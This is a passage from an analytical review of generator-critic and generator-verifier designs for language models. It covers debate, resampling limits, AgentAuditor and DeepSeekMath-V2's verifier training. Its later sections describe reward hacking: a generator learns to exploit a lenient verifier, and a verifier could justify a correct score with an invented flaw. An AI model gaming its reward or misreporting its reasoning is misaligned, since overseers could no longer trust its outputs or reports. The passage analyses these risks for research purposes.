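If every repair succeeds (p_r = 1), the critic must be more accurate than the generator. This condition is too weak when repairs can fail, although the paper at one point treats it as the general rule. With a generator that is right 80% of the time, the critic needs an accuracy above 80% if p_r is 1, above 89% if p_r is 0.5, and above 95% if p_r is 0.2.

### How well has the condition been tested?

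The paper says the condition correctly predicts the direction of the effect on all nine of its task types, although its table lists ten. It labels the critic's accuracy on each task "high" or "low" without giving a number, and assigns p_r by type of task. The table below uses the paper's other values to calculate how accurate the critic would have to be. The changes are for Claude 4 Sonnet, in percentage points.

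| Task | p_g | p_r | Accuracy needed | Label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty cells | 0.19 | 1.0 | 19% | high | +27.4 |
| Repairing faulty cells | 0.21 | 0.5 | 35% | high | +26.1 |
| Locating one error | 0.67 | 1.0 | 67% | high | +0.2 |
| Error questions (MMTU) | 0.82 | 1.0 | 82% | high | +2.0 |
| Matching records | 0.98 | 1.0 | 98% | high | +2.0 |
| Matching columns | 0.97 | 0.4 | 99% | low | −1.0 |
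| Describing a table, several answers | 0.54 | 0.2 | 85% | low | −1.8 |
| Filling in values | 0.76 | 0.2 | 94% | low | −12.0 |
| Writing workflows | 0.87 | 0.2 | 97% | low | −1.6 |
| Describing a table, one answer | 0.92 | 0.2 | 98% | low | −15.0 |

For the two large gains, almost any critic would meet the condition. For matching records, the critic would need to be at least 98% accurate, and the label "high" is too vague to show whether it was. The gain there was only one question out of 50, and several of the other changes are also so small that their direction could be due to chance.

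The p_g column mixes F1 for faulty cells with factual consistency for workflows, and neither is the share of items that the generator got right. An F1 of 0.19 doesn't mean that 19% of cells had the right verdict, because F1 ignores the clean cells that the generator left alone.

A further test in the paper assigns values to p_c, but they don't measure the critic's accuracy. For faulty cells, Parmar and colleagues use the precision of the final output after debate (0.685) as p_c and the precision without a critic (0.279) as p_g, so finding that p_c is higher than p_g only restates that debate raised precision. For workflows, they use the share of added operations that addressed real problems (48.1%) as p_c. That share is some evidence of the quality of the critic's suggestions, but it doesn't measure how often the critic correctly accepted a sound operation.

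They also applied the condition to 19 published comparisons and report no false positives, meaning no cases where it predicted a benefit that didn't appear. But they assigned the labels after the results were known. Of the ten comparisons the paper lists, eight are labeled "helps" and had a positive result. The other two are labeled "hurts/neutral" and had a mixed result, so none of the ten clearly confirms a prediction of harm.

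One of the eight successes is the gain that Du and colleagues reported on GSM8K. The paper labels the critic's accuracy on this benchmark "high" because computation can check each step of such problems. But debate lowered the accuracy of four of the ten teams that Wynn and colleagues tested on GSM8K. If the critic's accuracy depends only on the task, the condition wrongly predicts gains for those four teams. If it also depends on the models, someone has to measure it before the condition can predict anything.

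An appendix to the paper proposes a score meant to avoid this circularity by depending only on the task. A task gets one point if it has several outputs, one if the critic can check outputs against the table, and one if the set of possible answers is small. The score separates the gains from the losses in the paper, but it has not been tested on other tasks.

In a stricter test, Reitich estimated his two rates on two sets of arithmetic problems and used them to predict accuracy after revision on a third. The predictions for each level of difficulty were off by 1 to 5 points on average, depending on the models. When he changed the mix of easy and hard problems, predictions from a single pair of rates for all levels were off by 7.1 points on average, and those from separate rates for each level by 3.8. The rates can therefore predict new results, but only for the same models and procedure,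 and for problems much like those used to estimate them.

### When one step depends on another

The formulas so far treat each answer separately, but the steps of a workflow often build on one another. Suppose one operation turns text into dates and the next extracts the year. If a false objection makes the generator drop the first operation, the second fails too. In a list of faulty cells, a false objection to one entry would affect only that entry.

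Parmar and colleagues add this to their condition as follows, for k items and a generator that accepts a share α of the criticism:

change ≈ k·α·(rescue − damage)·(1 − ρβ)

ρ measures how strongly the items depend on one another, from 0 to 1, and β is the number of items that one bad criticism corrupts. The estimated β is about 1.3 for workflows and 0 for faulty cells.

They say that dependence amplifies the harm, but in the formula it reduces the harm. With ρ at 0.5 and β at 1.3, the last factor is 0.35, which shrinks a predicted loss by almost two thirds. With ρ at 1, the factor is −0.3, which turns the loss into a gain. To match their explanation, the formula would have to increase only the damage, for example by multiplying it by (1 + ρβ). Even then, it would leave out the benefit of repairing an early step that later steps rely on.

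In the formula, α also just scales the effect of debate and can't change whether debate helps. That holds only if the generator accepts good and bad criticism equally often. When Parmar and colleagues prompted the generator to act only on criticism that cited evidence, it accepted 60.3% of the points instead of 95.3%, and it mostly rejected the unfounded ones. This selectivity reduces damage more than rescue, so it can turn a net loss into a net gain.

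Small risks also add up when every step has to be right. Suppose that revision spoils 16% of sound steps and repairs 21% of faulty ones, as the single critic's flags did in the example. If the steps were independent, a flawless ten-step workflow would stay flawless only 17% of the time, and one with a single faulty step would become flawless about 4% of the time.

In experiments by Samanta and colleagues, a model reached the right answer two to four times as often when it restarted its reasoning from a point before the first error as when it continued from text that still contained the error. The uncorrected error may explain only part of this difference. Errors may be easier both to find and to fix on easier problems, and a model that restarts earlier can change more of its solution. The location of the first error was also uncertain, because three other models identified it and all three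 agreed in only 51% of cases.

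## How should generators and verifiers be designed differently?

Generators working on the same question succeed if at least one of their answers is right, because a verifier can then pick it out. They therefore benefit from variety, even if some attempts are poor. A verifier has to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it benefits from evidence it can check and from a threshold for flagging answers that is set according to what happens to the flagged ones.

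### Keep the attempts apart

Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. Three agents working independently will produce at least one correct answer 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If the second and third agents copy the first agent's answer, the figure stays at 20%. A method that only chooses among finished answers can't score higher than coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate.

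Using different models can raise coverage further. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSwitch, in which one model answers a question several times. If its answers all agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise another model tries, and a final vote gives more weight to models that are consistent or have a better record. No model reads another's answers. With two models and a simple vote, stopping early loses nothing, because if eight attempts by the first model agree, eight by the second can at most produce a tie. The rule saved about a third of the 16 attempts allowed.

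In a test with 15 attempts per question, ModelSwitch scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Two systems in which the same three models read one another's work scored 49.6% and 52.6%, no better than the best single model's 53% with one attempt. The test limited attempts rather than tokens, and the weighted vote may explain part of the lead. ModelSwitch also cannot catch an error that the first model makes every time.

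### Selection can't exceed coverage

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system that replaces the final vote with a comparison of the agents' reasoning. A program splits each agent's solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each branching point, an auditor model sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better-supported branch.

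In one example, six friends eat 36 slices of cheese pizza and 24 of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need three of each. One agent added all the slices together before converting them to pizzas. Another counted Kate as a seventh eater, although the problem only says what her friends ate. Majority voting chose a wrong answer, while the auditor rejected both mistakes at the steps where they occurred and kept the remaining agent's answer.

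The auditor's input includes how many agents took each branch, though its instructions are to ignore popularity. To reduce its bias towards the majority, Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying levels of support.

They also measured the most that any selection method could gain. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, a vote among three agents got 29.8% of the questions right. In 83.1% of the vote's errors, no agent had given the right answer, so perfect selection would have scored only 41.7%. The table shows how close each method came to that limit. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, give the percentage points each method gained by correcting the vote and lost by overruling it when it was right.

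| Method | Right answers | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | – | – |
| Judge that reads all three solutions | 30.5% | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Auditor, untrained | 32.3% | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Auditor, trained | 34.2% | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Perfect selection | 41.7% | 11.9 | 0 |

The ordinary judge corrected more errors than the untrained auditor, but it also overruled twice as many correct majority answers. So before training, comparing the branches helped mainly by preserving correct answers.

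An auditor that acts on disagreement can't help when everyone agrees. The three agents gave the same answer to 40.1% of the MuSiQue questions, and only 37.6% of those answers were right. (The scoring required a match with an accepted answer, so it may have rejected some correct answers in unusual wording.)

The experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics, replacing the vote with the auditor added 3 to 4 points for the weakest model but less than 1 point for Qwen2.5-7B, whose vote was already right more than 92% of the time.

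Comparing coverage with the vote's accuracy shows whether to work on the generators or the verifier. If coverage is barely higher, better selection can't achieve much, and the generators need more knowledge, better tools or greater variety. If coverage is much higher, a better verifier helps more. The comparison works best for open-ended questions, because lucky guesses inflate coverage on multiple-choice tests.

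### Give the verifier evidence

In the data-cleaning study, Parmar and colleagues tested whether a critic does less harm when it can run code. Their critic wrote and ran short Python programs on the data, so it could count values or list columns before objecting. In one version, the generator also had to ignore any objection that didn't cite specific evidence from the data. The table shows Claude 4 Sonnet's factual consistency on workflows, which is the share of operations that target existing columns.

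| Set-up | Factual consistency |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.814 |
| Generator checks its own work by running code | 0.801 |
| Separate critic, text only | 0.743 |
| Separate critic that runs code | 0.817 |
| Separate critic that runs code, evidence required | 0.867 |

Letting the critic run code removed the loss caused by the text-only critic. Qwen3 235B showed the same pattern on 47 tasks, scoring 0.907 alone, 0.793 with a text-only critic and 0.930 with one that ran code. The 5.3-point gain over Claude working alone was statistically significant, but it appeared only when the generator also required evidence.

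Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate critic is essential, based on a two-by-two comparison of a separate critic and code execution. But the condition with both also includes the evidence requirement, so the comparison can't separate the requirement's effect from the critic's. An additional result helps separate them. A critic that ran code without the requirement scored 0.817, only 1.6 points above the 0.801 for self-checking with code, and adding the requirement raised the score by another 5.0 points. A generator that checked its own work under the same requirement might have done as well, but the study didn't test this.

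The score also measures only whether operations target real columns. A few lines of ordinary code could check this by comparing every operation with the list of columns, so this part of the job doesn't need a language model. Requiring evidence can also raise the score by shortening workflows, because dropping doubtful operations raises the share that target real columns even if the table ends up no cleaner. With the text-only critic, requiring evidence cut the average workflow to 9.4 operations, fewer than the generator wrote alone.

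*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models are too lenient when they judge an answer they have just written. A proof generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. But generation and verification don't require separate models. The final system used one model for both, in separate runs, after it had been trained to judge proofs.

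### What should happen to a flagged answer?

A system can rewrite a flagged answer, withhold it, send it to a person, or discard it and generate new ones until the verifier accepts one. The table compares these four options for the earlier batch, in which 80 of 100 answers were right. It uses the same single verifier and the same assumptions about rewriting and expert review, plus the assumption that the generator has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly.

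| What happens to flagged answers | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 71.4 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Withhold | 64 | 6 | 30 |
| Send to a person | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Try again until accepted | 91.4 | 8.6 | 0 |

Withholding flagged answers removes 14 wrong answers but also 16 right ones, so it is worthwhile here if a wrong answer does at least 1.14 times (16/14) as much harm as a right answer does good. Sending flagged answers to a person gives the best result, but it takes 30 reviews.

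Trying again looks almost as good only because every question in the example is equally easy. Suppose the generator always succeeds on 75 of the questions and has a 20% chance on each of the other 25. Its average is still 80%, and withholding gives the same result as before. But trying again now delivers only 85 right answers, because the system keeps retrying the hard questions until the verifier wrongly accepts an answer.

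### Why more attempts can't make up for a weak verifier

On a single question, let p be the chance that an attempt is right, while s and f are again the verifier's recall and false-alarm rate. Each attempt has one of three results:

- The verifier accepts a right answer, with probability p(1 − f).
- The verifier accepts a wrong answer, with probability (1 − p)(1 − s).
- The verifier rejects the answer, and the process starts again.

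Rejected attempts don't affect the final answer, so the chance that the accepted answer is right is

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s))

With s at 0.7 and f at 0.2, the probability that an accepted answer is right is 91% if p is 0.8 but only 40% if p is 0.2. More attempts make the verifier more likely to eventually accept an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. To reach 90% when p is 0.2, the verifier would have to flag 97.8% of wrong answers instead of 70%.

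Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this limit in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the unit tests of two benchmarks as verifiers, then ran much larger sets of hidden tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Some models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues explain this by suggesting that weaker models understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern even if the tests catch an equal share of every model's errors, because a lower p alone lowers the limit.

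They also calculated how many attempts to make when wrong programs cause harm. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost 0 to 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero. If a wrong answer loses c times as many points as a right one earns, another attempt is worthwhile only if an accepted answer has more than a c/(1 + c) chance of being right. When c is 1, that threshold is 50%, so a question whose accepted answers are right at most 40% of the time isn't worth even one attempt.

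The best number of attempts is low because the questions still open after several attempts are mostly hard. In the mixed batch above, 15 easy and 15 hard questions remain after one attempt. After three attempts, fewer than one easy question and about five hard ones remain on average. Only about half of the answers accepted on the fourth attempt would be right.

The rule for flagging should therefore depend on what happens after a flag. The table applies the formula to the three independent verifiers from the earlier examples.

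| Rule | Limit if p = 0.8 | Limit if p = 0.2 | Average attempts if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 91% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Reject if any of three objects | 99% | 83% | 8.1 |
| Reject if at least two object | 94% | 51% | 2.8 |
| Reject only if all three object | 86% | 27% | 1.4 |

Requiring all three verifiers to object was the only rule that helped when the generator rewrote flagged answers, because a false alarm can lead it to spoil a correct answer. It is the worst rule when the generator starts over instead, since a false alarm then only leads to another attempt. The figures are optimistic because real verifiers miss many of the same errors.

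*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) compares Weaver, its system for combining imperfect verifiers, with a naive combination of verifiers and with majority voting. According to the formula, such a system has to lower the share of wrong answers that pass by more than it lowers the share of right answers that pass. It can't do this for errors that every verifier misses.

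A system can also try to raise p between attempts. Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) the Silver Bullet?*, had agents debate how to summarise code and translate it between programming languages. Their judge found no acceptable answer for 157 of 200 summaries and 115 of 250 translations. In a revised version, the debate ended as soon as the judge accepted an answer, and otherwise restarted with the judge's reasons for the failure. This feedback could make the next attempt more likely to succeed, which retrying alone can't do, but if the judge's reasons were unsound, it would bring back the risks of acting on bad criticism.

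### Training a verifier to be right

Training rewards a model for some kinds of output, which then become more frequent. A critic that earned a reward for every objection would learn to object to everything. To avoid this, Shao and colleagues rewarded their verifier for matching the verdicts of human experts. The experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier's reward was

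1 − |its score − the experts' score|

A verifier could still earn the full reward while giving a bad reason for its score. If a proof failed because of a division by zero, the verifier could score it 0 but blame an invented mistake elsewhere, which would mislead a generator that had to repair the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score earned little if the verifier had invented the flaw behind it. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier gave those ratings, so they aren't independent evidence that the analyses improved.

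### How a generator learns to exploit a verifier

If the verifier's approval is the generator's reward, every wrong answer it accepts reinforces an error. With the same verifier and a generator with a p of 0.2, only 40% of the accepted answers are right, so 60% of the rewards go to wrong ones. If the verifier tends to accept proofs that call a difficult case "similar" to an easy one, the generator will make that claim more often, including where the cases aren't similar. The verifier's recall then falls, although the verifier hasn't changed, because recall depends on which errors the generator makes. Stroebl and colleagues warn of this risk but don't measure it.

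DeepSeekMath-V2's generator received 76% of its reward for the quality of its proof and 24% for an honest assessment of that proof. If the self-assessment was otherwise sound, a perfect proof rated as perfect earned 1, while a worthless proof earned 0.24 if the generator admitted the failure and 0 if it claimed success. The generator therefore earned more by fixing a flaw before submitting the proof than by admitting the failure or claiming success.

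This reward still relied on the verifier's scores, so the verifier had to keep up with the generator. Shao and colleagues retrained it on new, automatically labelled proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no flaw held up, it got a 1. The remaining proofs were discarded or sent to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and the researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

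For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the checks, preferably those that reported flaws, to revise the best proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results show that a trained verifier can guide revision on difficult proofs, but not how much the training contributed, because the system also used far more computation than a single attempt.

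Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training a Nemotron model for olympiad mathematics, says their success showed the importance of verifying proofs and selecting the final one.

The paper also covers systems that write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so s is 1 and the limit on repeated attempts disappears. The formal statement still has to match the intended problem, and this method doesn't work for tasks that nobody can state formally.

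### How to test a design

To decide whether a critic is worth using, its designers need the five rates in the table, measured on answers whose correctness they know. The answers should come from the generator that the system will use, since a critic that catches planted errors may miss the generator's own. The last column shows how many of the 100 answers in the batch count towards each rate.

| Rate | What to measure | Answers available |
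|---|---|---|
| p | Share of first answers that are right | 100 |
| s | Share of wrong answers that the verifier flags | 20 |
| f | Share of right answers that the verifier flags | 80 |
| r | Share of flagged wrong answers that revision corrects | 14 |
| d | Share of flagged right answers that revision ruins | 16 |

A hundred answers are far too few to estimate r precisely. With only 14 flagged wrong answers, an estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 80 such answers, or nearly 600 answers in all. The answers should come from different questions, because repeated answers to one question tend to share errors. The designers should choose instructions and thresholds on one set of questions and measure the rates on another. They should count unfinished replies separately from wrong answers.

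The verifier should judge every answer before anyone revises it, so that its verdicts on the original answers are recorded. To measure r and d, the generator should revise only flagged answers. Flagged answers may be harder to repair or easier to spoil than the rest, so rates measured on all answers could be misleading. The balance of rescue and damage then predicts the change in accuracy. If the prediction fails on new questions, the rates probably vary with difficulty and should be estimated separately for easy and hard questions.

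The baseline should use as many tokens as the system with the critic. In Parmar and colleagues' main workflow experiment, Claude used about four times as many tokens with the critic as without it, so the baseline could make about four independent attempts. The baseline can then take a vote if answers can match, or have the same verifier choose the best attempt if they can't. A second control should replace flagged answers with fresh attempts. If fresh attempts do as well as revisions, the flags were useful but the written criticism added nothing.

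Both systems should answer the same questions, and the comparison should focus on those that only one of them gets right. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which does this. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, 40 are answered correctly only by the new system and 25 only by the baseline. The new system is 3 percentage points ahead, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. Designers need to measure the rates again whenever the generator changes, because the new generator will make different errors.
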